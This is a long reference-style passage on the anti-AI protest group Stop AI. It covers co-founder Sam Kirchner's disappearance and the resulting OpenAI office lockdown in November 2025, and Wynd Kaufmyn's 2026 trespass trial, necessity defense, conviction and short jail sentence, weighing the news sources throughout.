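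## The disappearance of Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI office lockdown

Sam Kirchner, one of the two people due to stand trial with Kaufmyn, disappeared on November 21, 2025, the day of their hearing. Stop AI had just expelled him for allegedly punching its leader, Matthew Hall, in a quarrel over money. Callers told the San Francisco police that he intended to kill people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff in the city to stay inside. No attack came, and nobody has publicly shown that Kirchner had a weapon. None of the coverage mentions a criminal charge against him for threats or assault.

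### The quarrel inside the group

Nearly everything public about the quarrel comes from Hall and other members of Stop AI. Kirchner's side of it is missing.

In Hall's account, published in the Greek newspaper To Vima's *Η περίεργη εξαφάνιση του Σαμ Κίρχνερ, ακτιβιστή κατά της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2025), Kirchner disagreed with the others at a meeting on Saturday, November 15, about the wording of messages for a coming protest. He got so upset that the meeting broke up, and he left saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. That evening he demanded access to the group's money. Hall said he refused because Kirchner's behavior made him worry about what the money might pay for, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Members had also been fighting over control of the group's social media accounts, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance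 leads to grueling search*.

Other accounts put the assault later. Stop AI said on Saturday, November 22, that it had happened "earlier this week". City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that Kirchner vanished two days after the assault, which would put the assault on Wednesday the 19th. So the group had between two and six days to decide what to do about him.

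Stop AI said that members met Kirchner later on the day of the assault, and that he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Hall said that when he and Kirchner spoke a few days later, Kirchner was apologetic but seemed torn. Kirchner told him that the movement's slow progress had exhausted him and that he no longer believed nonviolence was working. Kirchner apparently told a friend at their last meeting that he was finished with it all and that it was too late for nonviolence, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026. He did not name a target or describe a plan in either account.

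Stop AI said in its statement that Kirchner had hit a member who refused him access to funds, and that his behavior and his remarks about nonviolence made this member afraid that he might get a weapon. City Journal went further and wrote that he wanted the group's money to buy a weapon. The statement didn't say that, and City Journal seems to have combined its two claims.

The group kept Kirchner away from the money, expelled him, and told the police it was concerned about AI developers' safety. It didn't give a date for that warning. To Vima reports that members dealt with the matter privately for some days, but also that they contacted the police again on Friday, so the first warning probably came before he disappeared.

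### Friday, November 21, 2025

Members were last in touch with Kirchner on Thursday evening. At about 3:40 the next morning he posted on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI." (X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, which appears in KQED's link.) This may have been the public acknowledgment he had promised, but it did not mention the assault.

All three defendants were supposed to speak at an 8 a.m. press conference on the courthouse steps, but Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke without Kirchner. He also missed the court hearing, and Judge Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest.

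That same morning, members went to his apartment in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. According to Techdirt, Remmelt Ellen wrote that Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind, and added, "I hope he's alive." To Vima reported that members went to the apartment because he hadn't turned up in court. They then called the police and warned the security teams of the big AI companies.

Just before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man allegedly making threats and intending to harm people at 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. WIRED, which broke the story, took these details from Citizen, an app that tracks emergency calls. Citizen had also archived a police radio recording in which someone names the suspect and says he may have bought weapons to target other OpenAI locations. There is no sign that Kirchner was near the building.

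In the afternoon OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay in the office. On the company's Slack, a member of the communications team named the man, said he was "from StopAI", and wrote that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The team posted three pictures of him and said he had been at the company's offices before. Later a senior member of the security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the precautions would continue during the assessment. Anyone leaving the building was to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

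None of the coverage gives the time the lockdown ended. Omni writes that the headquarters was cordoned off, but WIRED, which saw the messages to staff, describes only an instruction to stay inside and advice about leaving.

Stop AI published Kirchner's name, which WIRED had left out, in a statement at about 9:40 on Saturday morning. The statement described the assault, the expulsion and the empty apartment. It said that members hadn't thought he was an immediate danger or had the means to get a weapon, but now feared he "may be a danger to himself or others".

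### Who said he was dangerous

Reports of the threat mix claims from several people, some of whom had heard them from someone else.

| Claim | Who made it, and to whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner punched Hall | Hall, to reporters; Stop AI, in its public statement | Hall says it happened to him |
| Kirchner had given up on nonviolence | Hall, to reporters; a friend, in the Wall Street Journal report that Omni summarizes | Their conversations with Kirchner |
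| He might get a weapon and use it on AI company staff | Stop AI, first to the police and then publicly | Hall's fear, based on Kirchner's behavior and remarks |
| He had wanted to buy high-powered weapons | Two people who said they knew him, to the San Francisco police, according to To Vima | They said he had told people so earlier |
| He threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people" | Callers to the police on November 21, according to the San Francisco Standard as quoted by Techdirt | Unclear whether the callers heard the threat themselves |
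| He may already have bought weapons | A voice on the police radio, according to WIRED | Probably the 911 call |
| He had expressed interest in hurting OpenAI staff | OpenAI's communications team, to employees | "Our information", with no source given |
| He could be armed and dangerous | The San Francisco police, in a warning that the Standard reported in early December | Probably the callers' reports |

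All eight of these pieces of evidence could come from a handful of people who knew Kirchner. Stop AI had told both the police and the AI companies about him, and according to Omni, his friends warned the police. If those friends were also the callers, the police warning and OpenAI's message to staff repeat what the group said rather than confirm it.

The claims about weapons also grew stronger as they were repeated. Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon, while the police radio report was that he may have bought several. City Journal called him "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed", though it conceded that it was unclear whether the 911 call was about him. That doubt seems excessive, since the recording included the suspect's name and KQED reported that the authorities believed the threats came from Kirchner. But their belief that he made threats does not show that he was armed.

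Stop AI said on Saturday that it was "unaware of any specific threat", which conflicts with the calls to police reporting a threat to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. The callers may have been acquaintances outside the group, or may have heard something that the people who wrote the statement hadn't. A caller may also have made a vague fear sound more definite to get the police to move quickly. It is impossible to tell without recordings of the calls.

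The police had good reason to warn that Kirchner "could be armed and dangerous." He had allegedly committed an assault and had reportedly renounced nonviolence, his apartment was empty, and he had helped blockade OpenAI's offices. Such a warning is advice about how to approach someone and doesn't require proof that he owns a gun.

Judges issue bench warrants when a defendant fails to appear, whatever the reason, and Kirchner missed a hearing about the blockades, so the warrant is not evidence of whether he made threats. Techdirt calls him a "fugitive", which is true in the sense that a warrant is outstanding, but nobody has established that he is hiding from the police, as the word suggests.

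### The search

Hall, the alleged victim of the beating and the main source of the warning about Kirchner, spent the next two and a half weeks looking for him in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area. He told SFGATE he was afraid that Kirchner's distress about AI might drive him to violence, and that Kirchner might come to harm.

Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, Fortune reported. On June 1, the day Kaufmyn's trial began, Gazetteer SF wrote that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished. When the reporter asked about him, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch: "We're worried about you and we really care about you." The Wall Street Journal also reported that nobody knew where he was, according to Omni's July summary.

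### What it cost Stop AI

The timing was bad for the group, which had hoped to go straight from the publicity over Altman's subpoena into its trial. The court postponed the trial instead, and Fortune wrote that the group's momentum "unraveled".

Members also told SFGATE that the court had voided the subpoena because Kirchner missed a hearing at which the lawyers were to discuss it. Hall called the loss "a heavy blow". But on the day Kirchner failed to appear, Judge Evangelista left the question to the trial judge, which is hard to reconcile with the members' explanation. Kirchner may also have missed a later hearing. Or the investigator may have been working for him, in which case Kirchner's disappearance gave the court an obvious reason to cancel the subpoena.

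Hall was so new to the job that Levy, who was at the courthouse on November 21, called him the interim leader. Within weeks of taking over, he was assaulted by a founder of the group and had to deal with a police search and the national press. Reichstadter was gone too, so by the end of 2025 both men who had started the blockades were outside the organization.

Stop AI already required its members to be nonviolent, so it didn't need a new rule to expel Kirchner. In April 2026, after the attack on Altman's house, it described the rule differently, writing that its current leadership was committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". The mention of statements matters because the group's founders had a poor record on them. According to Techdirt, Reichstadter wrote in September 2024, the month of the first blockade, that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional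 to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He remained one of the group's two central organizers for almost another year. Morgan doesn't mention the post in explaining why he left.

The group claimed in the same April post that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". No one has shown that its protests were violent, but the claim is harder to make about everything its founders wrote.

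Stop AI had sought publicity for the risk of extinction, but for months reporters mostly asked about Kirchner. Fortune brought him up in April, Gazetteer SF asked about him on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial, and Omni's summary in July listed him first among several violent incidents, although he had not attacked anyone at an AI company. The others were a firebomb attack on Altman's house and a shooting in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 shots at a politician's home and left a note reading "no data centers".

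Gazetteer SF wrote that most Stop AI events were poorly attended and that the group's organizers could be hard to reach, so it would be too simple to blame him alone for the empty press conference in June.

PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since the group was founded, but acknowledged that on February 12, 2024, before Stop AI existed, it had held a protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner, who was then organizing under the name "No AGI". Its statement circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum with WIRED's report and Stop AI's own statement, which readers there criticized. Stop AI's statement ended by telling Kirchner that he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader thought the slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people had been afraid for their lives, and wrote that Kirchner's time working on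 AI had to be over. Another pointed out that the line was presumably seriously hurting someone.

Kaufmyn evidently disagreed that he could never return. In her appeal to the camera the following June, she spoke of learning from past mistakes so that they could all "go forward in unity and fight this together". This was a humane message to a missing man who might be listening, and also an invitation to rejoin the cause, from a leader of a group that had said it expelled him for betraying its values.

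John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, had been one of the group's most useful allies. He had interviewed Kirchner in October 2024 for an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI" and made a documentary with the group that drew about 60,000 views. After the disappearance, he publicly begged Kirchner not to do anything violent. He then took both the interview and the documentary offline, and Stop AI lost much of its sympathetic coverage.

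The damage extended to AI safety campaigners who had taken no part in the blockades. Campaigners had mostly worked behind the scenes until then, and some were arguing for a mass movement modeled on climate activism. The lockdown raised doubts about whether such a movement was wise, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published within days of the lockdown.

### Did the group's message invite this?

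Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote Techdirt's article, thinks it did. In December 2024 she had asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". She is a committed opponent of the movement, and Stop AI's account had sworn at her by name, but her argument deserves an answer. If everyone is about to die, almost anything that might prevent it looks like a small sacrifice. Kirchner had reasoned this way about breaking the law, telling Sherman in an interview that a criminal record didn't matter to people who were going to be dead soon anyway. The same reasoning could also justify crimes more serious than trespass.

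Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI safety movement, said in remarks quoted by Futurism that people can hold such beliefs and still commit themselves to nonviolence, but that the beliefs incline them to think that "maybe any measure might be justifiable". City Journal also points to the effect of the group itself, which it describes as a community that kept raising the moral stakes. At one protest, a person dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

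Hall's account fits this argument well. A political campaign can take decades, so someone who expects extinction in one to three years would tend to get frustrated at slow progress. But Hall also describes a fight about wording and money, the kind that breaks up small organizations with no apocalyptic beliefs. Kirchner hasn't explained himself, and one man's reported remarks aren't enough to tell how much the predictions mattered.

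The other members are the best evidence against the view that the group's beliefs lead to violence. Kaufmyn repeated the one-to-three-year prediction on the morning Kirchner disappeared, yet she concluded that she should stand trial and, if necessary, go to jail. Of the roughly 20 people who shared the slogans, one allegedly hit a colleague. Even *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post that calls the Kirchner affair the first credible threat of political violence motivated by AI safety, treats the later firebombing at Altman's house as the first actual violence.

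The criticism of the blockades is weaker than the criticism of the rhetoric. Sitting down at a door and waiting for the police is quite unlike a secret attack, and it gets people used to accepting the consequences of what they do. But if disruption attracts people who will take risks, as Roger Hallam's theory holds, a small group that recruits this way needs to be good at noticing when a member's willingness to take risks turns into something more dangerous.

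Stop AI refused to give Kirchner the money, expelled him, told the police, warned the companies it regarded as humanity's enemies, and then published his name. As a result, it lost a founder and most of the goodwill it had gained from the subpoena. City Journal thought the group had created nearly all the conditions for an assassin to emerge, except friends willing to look away, and gave it credit for acting.

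Stop AI's response had flaws. If the assault happened on November 15, the public and perhaps the companies heard nothing for six days, while Kirchner, who had allegedly punched a colleague, was saying that nonviolence had failed. The group says it didn't think he was an immediate danger. That judgment was defensible, since he had apologized and no attack followed, though members plainly felt differently once they saw the empty apartment.

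Stop AI's actions that week are much better documented than any effect its slogans may have had on Kirchner, and judging by that record, it behaved as a nonviolent group should. It had been far more careless the previous year, when one founder wrote about bullets and remained a leader.

The group's case for nonviolence was also incomplete, because it rested largely on research suggesting that nonviolent disruption works. *You can't trust violence* similarly argues that attacks would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. These are good arguments, but they persuade only people who still believe peaceful methods have a chance, and according to Hall, Kirchner no longer did. To keep someone in that position nonviolent, a group needs members who think it is wrong to hurt people even when they expect to lose.

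## The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, June 2026

Kaufmyn was the only one of the three defendants to face a jury. She appeared for trial in San Francisco Superior Court on June 1, 2026. Rose Mishaan represented her, and Judge Michael Begert presided. On June 9, the District Attorney announced that the jury had found her guilty of all four charges.

Stop AI was counting on the necessity defense to win the trial. No published court record, lawyer's account or courtroom report shows whether Begert told the jurors they could consider it. He probably did, judging by the evidence he let them hear and by what Kaufmyn said after she lost.

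### A trial with one defendant

Nobody had seen Kirchner for six months, so he could hardly stand trial. Reichstadter was at City Hall with Kaufmyn that morning, but neither the court nor the prosecutors have publicly explained why he wasn't tried too. It may be because both men also faced charges over the 2024 blockades, whereas every known charge against Kaufmyn came from February 22, 2025, so hers was the simplest case to try. The San Francisco District Attorney gives its court number as 25404422, which seems to begin with the year of filing and would fit a case that prosecutors opened over the chained doors alone.

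Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest*. She had publicly admitted the blockade, but she needed a trial to argue a necessity defense.

Begert had apparently not ruled on the defense when the trial began. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Mishaan would argue for it in court that day.

### The prosecution's case

Assistant District Attorney Michael Foley gave a short account of a chained door, a 911 call and Kaufmyn's refusal to move to the sidewalk. There is no sign that the defense disputed any of it.

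It is unclear whether Kaufmyn testified. IBTimes UK reports that she "argued that her actions were necessary", but Mishaan could have made that argument for her. She had a constitutional right not to testify, but in practice a defendant who pleads necessity almost has to testify, because she must prove that she believed the act was necessary, and nobody else can speak to that directly. If she did testify, Foley could have asked her why she had helped to block an office on a Saturday, and what the chain could achieve that a protest on the sidewalk could not.

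After the verdict, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's summary of the evidence doesn't mention anyone being hurt or threatened, and none of the four charges required prosecutors to prove that Kaufmyn had endangered the public. Foley was more accurate when he said the jurors had "stayed focused on the facts of the case and the governing law".

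### What Stuart Russell told the jury

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, is the only defense witness named in any report. He coauthored the standard university textbook on AI, which lends him credibility.

Very little of what he said in court is public. IBTimes UK reports that he testified for the defense and argued that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees if they keep developing more capable AI, but it isn't clear from the article whether he made that argument on the witness stand. Nobody has published a transcript, and no report describes what limits Begert set on the testimony or how Foley cross-examined him.

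Less than four months before the trial, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the race between AI companies could risk human extinction. If he told the jury something similar, he would have helped Kaufmyn with two parts of the necessity defense, that the harm she feared was serious and that a reasonable person could fear it.

Russell could help Kaufmyn less with the rest of her defense. An expert on AI has no special knowledge of whether locking a door in Mission Bay would make extinction less likely. His own career could also have helped the prosecution argue that she had lawful alternatives. Foley could have pointed out that Russell shared Kaufmyn's fears and had testified about the dangers of AI at a congressional hearing in July 2023. Mishaan could have replied that three years later Congress still hadn't stopped anyone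 from building AGI.

Russell continued to support Kaufmyn after her conviction. He said she had "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and that it was more unreasonable to let private companies create such risks for private gain. Many people would agree with him, but the jurors weren't choosing between her conduct and OpenAI's. A company's recklessness does not by itself make it necessary to chain its doors.

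Even so, Kaufmyn got further than the antinuclear protesters at Lockheed, whose expert never got to testify, because Begert let a jury hear from Russell. Stop AI had wanted ordinary people to consider the threat from AI, and to some extent the jurors did. But few people outside the courtroom learned what Russell had told them, because of the lack of reporting from the trial.

### Why a federal judge restricted the same witness

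About a month earlier, Russell had testified in a much more famous trial in Oakland. Elon Musk's lawyers had hired him as their expert on AI. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI in 2015, was suing Altman and other former partners, alleging that they had "looted" a charity by turning it into a for-profit company.

On April 30, 2026, US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steve Molo protested that it was ironic to hide scientifically accepted risks from the jury. "We all could die because of AI," he said. The judge accepted that AI carried risks, but said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She said she wouldn't let the lawyers get sidetracked.

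The judge's ruling kept out the scenarios, but Russell still testified about the risks of AI. He listed discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, which put his fee at $5,000 an hour. He also testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

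Musk told the same jury that AI "could also kill everyone". He could say this because it explained why he had helped to start OpenAI, and the case was partly about what the founders had intended. Russell's opinion on extinction would have been useful mainly for showing that Musk was right. That had almost no bearing on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, since they could have done so even if AI were harmless.

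Courts admit evidence only if it helps to prove or disprove something that matters to the outcome. A defendant who claims necessity has to show that she was trying to prevent a significant evil and that her belief was reasonable, so evidence about the danger matters. Like Musk, Kaufmyn could tell the jury that she was afraid, but she also needed someone to show that her fear was reasonable. Testimony about the danger, which had been a distraction in Oakland, was therefore close to the center of her defense.

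This holds only if the necessity defense was at issue. If Begert had ruled it out at the start, Russell's views on extinction would have been little more relevant to a trespass charge than to Musk's contract and charity disputes.

Gonzalez Rogers may have doubted the extinction scenarios themselves as well as their relevance. She told Molo that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible". California judges can also exclude speculative expert opinion under the state Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*. Begert could have used that power to restrict Russell's testimony even with necessity at issue, but it isn't known whether he did.

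Both sets of lawyers had trouble connecting the danger to the legal question. Mishaan had to connect it to the blockade of one door on one Saturday. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* argued that Russell had made the race to AGI sound dangerous, but that Musk still had to connect the danger to particular decisions by OpenAI that broke the law.

Neither trial produced a finding about AI risk. Musk lost because the jury decided he had sued too late, PBS reported. Gonzalez Rogers had said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity. Kaufmyn's trial came closer to that than Musk's did, but it took place in state court and concerned four misdemeanors.

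### Did the jury get to consider necessity?

Several reports from August 2026, when Kaufmyn went to jail, imply that the jury considered her defense. IBTimes UK wrote that the jury rejected her argument, and her supporter David Krueger said it had rejected the defense. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), from an Israeli news site, reported that jurors were not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law. If these accounts are precise, Begert must have instructed the jury on the defense.

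These reports may be imprecise. They date from two months after the verdict, and neither news report mentions a jury instruction or describes the trial from inside the courtroom. IBTimes UK credits the Guardian for parts of its article, so some of the reports may repeat a single account. A reporter who knew that Kaufmyn had claimed necessity and lost could easily write that the jury had rejected her claim, even if the judge had never let jurors consider it.

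Russell's testimony is better evidence, since Begert had little reason to let him testify if necessity had already been ruled out. But judges sometimes hear the experts first and rule on the defense later. This happened in Washington State in January 2016, at the trial of the Delta 5, a group of climate activists who had blocked an oil train. Their lawyers urged Judge Anthony Howard not to rule on the necessity instruction until the jury had heard their experts, according to The Stranger (2016). One expert, Frank James, a doctor who had treated the family of a child killed in a pipeline explosion, testified about the health effects of moving oil by rail. After the jurors had heard days of testimony about necessity, Howard refused the instruction, so they couldn't consider the defense.

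The Hsiung decision gave Mishaan another possible reason to call Russell, which was to support a defense of mistaken belief. That defense would not have needed a necessity instruction. Russell's testimony would have been indirect evidence, though, because the issue would have been what Kaufmyn believed, and he could speak mainly about AI.

Kaufmyn's reaction to the verdict is the most persuasive clue that Begert let the jury consider necessity. She told Gazetteer SF that she was surprised the jury had convicted her on all four counts "given the testimony we had" from Russell, and added, "It really made me disappointed in humans." IBTimes UK reports that she felt "a wave of grief" because she thought her peers hadn't understood the danger. If Begert had forbidden the jurors to consider necessity, Russell's testimony could hardly have led to an acquittal on every count, and Kaufmyn would have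 had good reason to blame the judge rather than the jurors, but no report describes her doing so.

The length of the trial doesn't show whether it included the necessity defense. Kaufmyn had guessed that the trial would take ten days with the defense and fewer without it. There were seven working days from June 1 to June 9, and the court probably spent some of them choosing a jury. Seven is fewer than she guessed, but she didn't say whether she meant court days or calendar days, and the nine calendar days are close to her guess.

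The best reason to doubt that Begert gave the instruction is that California's appeals courts had repeatedly rejected the defense for political protesters, most recently in Hsiung's case. A judge who followed those decisions closely could have refused to give the instruction.

Begert also had a practical reason to let the jury consider necessity. Under the Judicial Council of California's guidance, a judge must give the necessity instruction if substantial evidence supports the defense and the defendant is relying on it, even if her lawyer forgets to ask. Wrongly refusing the instruction risks having a conviction overturned. Giving it too readily is less risky, because a convicted defendant can't complain that she got the instruction she wanted, and prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. If Begert expected the jury to convict, giving the instruction was the safest way to keep the conviction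 from being overturned.

The court's file should record whether the judge gave or refused each written instruction the lawyers proposed, because California law requires judges to mark that decision on the instruction and sign it.

Whether Begert gave the instruction matters for any appeal. If he refused it, Kaufmyn could ask an appeals court to rule that her evidence was good enough for a jury, a legal question that can produce a precedent. If he gave it, she would have to challenge the jurors' view of the evidence, which appeals courts rarely overturn. A favorable ruling at trial may therefore have left her with a weaker appeal. In California, a misdemeanor appeal normally goes first to a panel of judges within the same superior court, so she would be several steps from a ruling that bound the whole state. No report mentions an appeal.

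### What the verdict decided

The jury decided that prosecutors had proved all four charges against Kaufmyn for what she did on one afternoon. If Begert allowed the necessity defense, the jury also decided that Kaufmyn hadn't proved it.

The verdict doesn't show which part of the defense failed. Jurors in a criminal trial normally return a *general verdict*, finding the defendant guilty or not guilty on each count without giving reasons. Kaufmyn had to prove every element of necessity, so a juror who found one missing had to reject the whole defense. The jurors didn't have to agree on which element was missing. Some may have thought the danger was too remote, while others may have thought she should have protested from the sidewalk.

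The jurors could all have believed Russell and still voted to convict because they didn't think blocking a closed office was necessary. The verdict therefore isn't evidence that they failed to understand the danger, though Kaufmyn may be right that they did.

The conviction suggests that her defense wasn't close to succeeding. California requires a unanimous verdict in criminal trials, so one juror convinced of necessity could have prevented a conviction. If Begert gave the necessity instruction, no juror was convinced enough to hold out.

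The verdict does not bind other courts. If Reichstadter or Kirchner ever stands trial, his lawyers can ask for the necessity defense again, and a new jury will decide on the evidence it hears. Kaufmyn could also raise the defense again if prosecutors charged her over a later blockade. But a prosecutor who knows that a jury convicted her despite testimony from one of the world's best-known AI researchers will be more confident about trying the next case.

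The jury also did not decide whether OpenAI's work is safe. IBTimes UK reports that by August Kaufmyn had begun to feel vindicated because prominent political figures were voicing similar fears. It also cites a letter from more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies warning of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond human understanding or control. This may help her cause, but it does little for her legal defense, which depends on what a reasonable person would have believed in February 2025. A prosecutor could use the politicians' new interest against her, since it suggests that lawful persuasion was starting to work.

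### The count that the judge dismissed

Kaufmyn was probably left with three convictions, although most reports list four. At her press conference on June 22, Mishaan said that Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", Gazetteer SF reported. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on that count, so he must have dismissed it after the verdict. California judges can do this, for instance when they find the evidence legally insufficient for a conviction.

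The reports that list four convictions don't really contradict Mishaan. The District Attorney's announcement of June 9 correctly gives the jury's verdict, and IBTimes UK attributed the list of charges it published in August to the District Attorney's office. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, broadcast the week Kaufmyn was in jail, said that a court had convicted her in June of "interfering with a business and other charges", which matches the jury's verdict. But the program's website also said she was serving a sentence for charges including that one, which is wrong if Begert had thrown it out. Reporters most likely relied on the June announcement and missed what happened afterwards.

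Mishaan's remark is the only public source for the dismissal. She is probably right, since she had been in the case and had no obvious reason to invent a ruling that prosecutors could easily disprove. Begert's reasoning is less clear. He may have decided that the law's free speech exemption covered a political protest outside a company's doors, or that he had explained the exemption badly to the jury. He may also have thought it unconstitutional to apply the law to Kaufmyn.

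Whichever it was, he evidently didn't think the First Amendment protected the whole blockade, because he left the other three convictions in place, including the one for unlawful assembly. Trespass could still serve as the underlying crime for that conviction.

The dismissal was a success for Mishaan, but it did not support Stop AI's main argument because it had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The same reasoning could protect someone protesting against a bank or a clothing company. The dismissed charge was also the least serious of the four. Prosecutors could have appealed, because a higher court can restore a jury's guilty verdict without a second trial, but no report mentions that they did.

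## The jail sentence and how it compares with another San Francisco protest case

In June 2026 the court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. It also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could settle through 128 hours of community service. A week after she went to jail, a different San Francisco judge sentenced seven people to 30 days each for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins prosecuted both cases.

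### From 14 days to seven

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that her client would serve only seven days of the 14-day sentence because each day in jail would earn her two days of credit. The credit comes from section 4019 of the California Penal Code, which lets county jail prisoners earn one day off in every four-day period for doing assigned work and another for obeying the rules. A prisoner who earns both completes four days of a sentence in two days of custody.

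Mishaan's two days include the day Kaufmyn actually spent in jail. If each day had earned her two *extra* days, she would have been out on the fifth. This credit differs from credit for time served, which covers days in custody before sentencing, although Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) describes the sentence as 14 days "minus time served". Kaufmyn had spent few or no days in custody before sentencing, since police had cited her at OpenAI's door and she was free when the jury convicted her. The seven days depended on her behavior, because a jail can withhold the credits from prisoners who refuse work or break the rules.

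The 128 hours of community service would take sixteen eight-hour days, much longer than the jail term. No report gives the amount of money the service would replace.

The sentence was lighter than she had expected. On the first day of her trial, she guessed that a conviction would bring about 30 days in jail and told Gazetteer SF, "I'm willing to accept the consequences". Three convictions probably remained, each carrying up to six months.

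### Surrender and time served

Kaufmyn surrendered on Friday, August 14, the day after her 69th birthday, at the Hall of Justice at 850 Bryant Street, where Stop AI had once expected its first trial. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026), a San Francisco Standard article, describes her altering an old pair of jeans while she talked to reporters, then buying coffee and doughnuts for her send-off at the courthouse. NDTV reported that sheriff's deputies handcuffed her while supporters outside called for her release.

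She had already spent short periods in jail during decades of activism over nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine, according to International Business Times UK.

She recorded a statement for Democracy Now! by phone on Wednesday, August 19, her sixth day in jail. If the jail counted her first day, Friday, as a full day, as California courts generally do, her seven-day sentence ended on Thursday, August 20. No report describes her release.

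She apparently didn't try to delay the sentence. California gives defendants 30 days to appeal a misdemeanor judgment, so she would have had to file by about July 22, more than three weeks before she surrendered. No appeal is publicly known. An appeal could have cleared her record or produced a ruling on the necessity defense, but unless a judge had put the sentence on hold, she would have served all of it long before a higher court heard her case.

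### Was she the first person jailed for protesting AI?

The claim is false if taken literally. Guido Reichstadter had been in the county jail in December 2025, accused of violating his stay-away order. Police had also arrested other Stop AI members since 2024, and some of them may have spent a few hours in a cell.

Police had also arrested protesters from outside the group. In April 2024 they arrested nine Google employees who were occupying company offices to protest a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On August 10, 2026, four days before Kaufmyn surrendered, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police ended the protest after two hours, arrested 13 people for unlawful entry and took them to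 three police stations. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organized the protest, where a student organizer spoke about jobs, drinking water and the industry's spending on elections.

A narrower and more plausible claim is that Kaufmyn was the first person convicted and sentenced to jail for protesting against the development of AI. No earlier case has turned up, but one would be hard to rule out because county courts hand out short misdemeanor sentences every day and few make the news. The claim also depends on what counts as a protest against AI, since a jail sentence for blocking a data center might or might not qualify. Wilkins writes that a growing number of Americans have faced arrest over AI in some form, including at town hall meetings.

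News outlets were more careful in their articles than in their headlines. International Business Times UK and Democracy Now! both wrote that she "is believed to be" the first, without saying who believed it. NDTV attributed the claim to her supporters. ynet put "first in the world" in quotation marks in its headline and wrote "apparently" in the text. Al Bawaba made the broadest claim, reporting that people considered hers the first conviction of any kind for anti-AI activity. That is doubtful, because an earlier protester could have pleaded guilty to a minor charge without anyone noticing.

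### The Rosa Parks comparison

David Krueger said that Kaufmyn, as the first person to go to jail over AI risk, "could go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Krueger founded Evitable, an AI safety nonprofit that Stop AI's press coordinator described to Gazetteer SF as loosely affiliated with the group.

Kaufmyn played down the comparison because her sentence was so short, according to International Business Times UK. But Parks spent only a few hours in custody in December 1955 after refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and the court fined her $14 including costs. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, had arrested the teenager Claudette Colvin for the same thing nine months earlier.

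Parks became famous because tens of thousands of Black residents boycotted the city's buses for more than a year after her arrest, while a separate federal lawsuit overturned the segregation law. She had broken the rule she opposed, so anyone who heard about her arrest could see what was wrong with the rule. People can't tell from Kaufmyn's arrest alone what she objected to, because it wasn't the law of trespass. Krueger said only that Kaufmyn *could* be remembered like Parks, and that would require a movement far bigger than Stop AI.

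The August coverage also included Stuart Russell's statement of support. For the opposing view, reporters reused a remark Jenkins had made two months earlier about protesters who endanger public safety. The remark came from the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of the verdict, so she was praising the jury's decision, not commenting on the jail term.

### What the coverage carried

The trial had opened with almost no press attention, and the verdict got short reports based on the prosecutors' announcement, such as Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). In August, the Guardian, the San Francisco Standard and a national broadcast in the United States covered the story, as did news sites in Britain, India, Israel and the Arab world.

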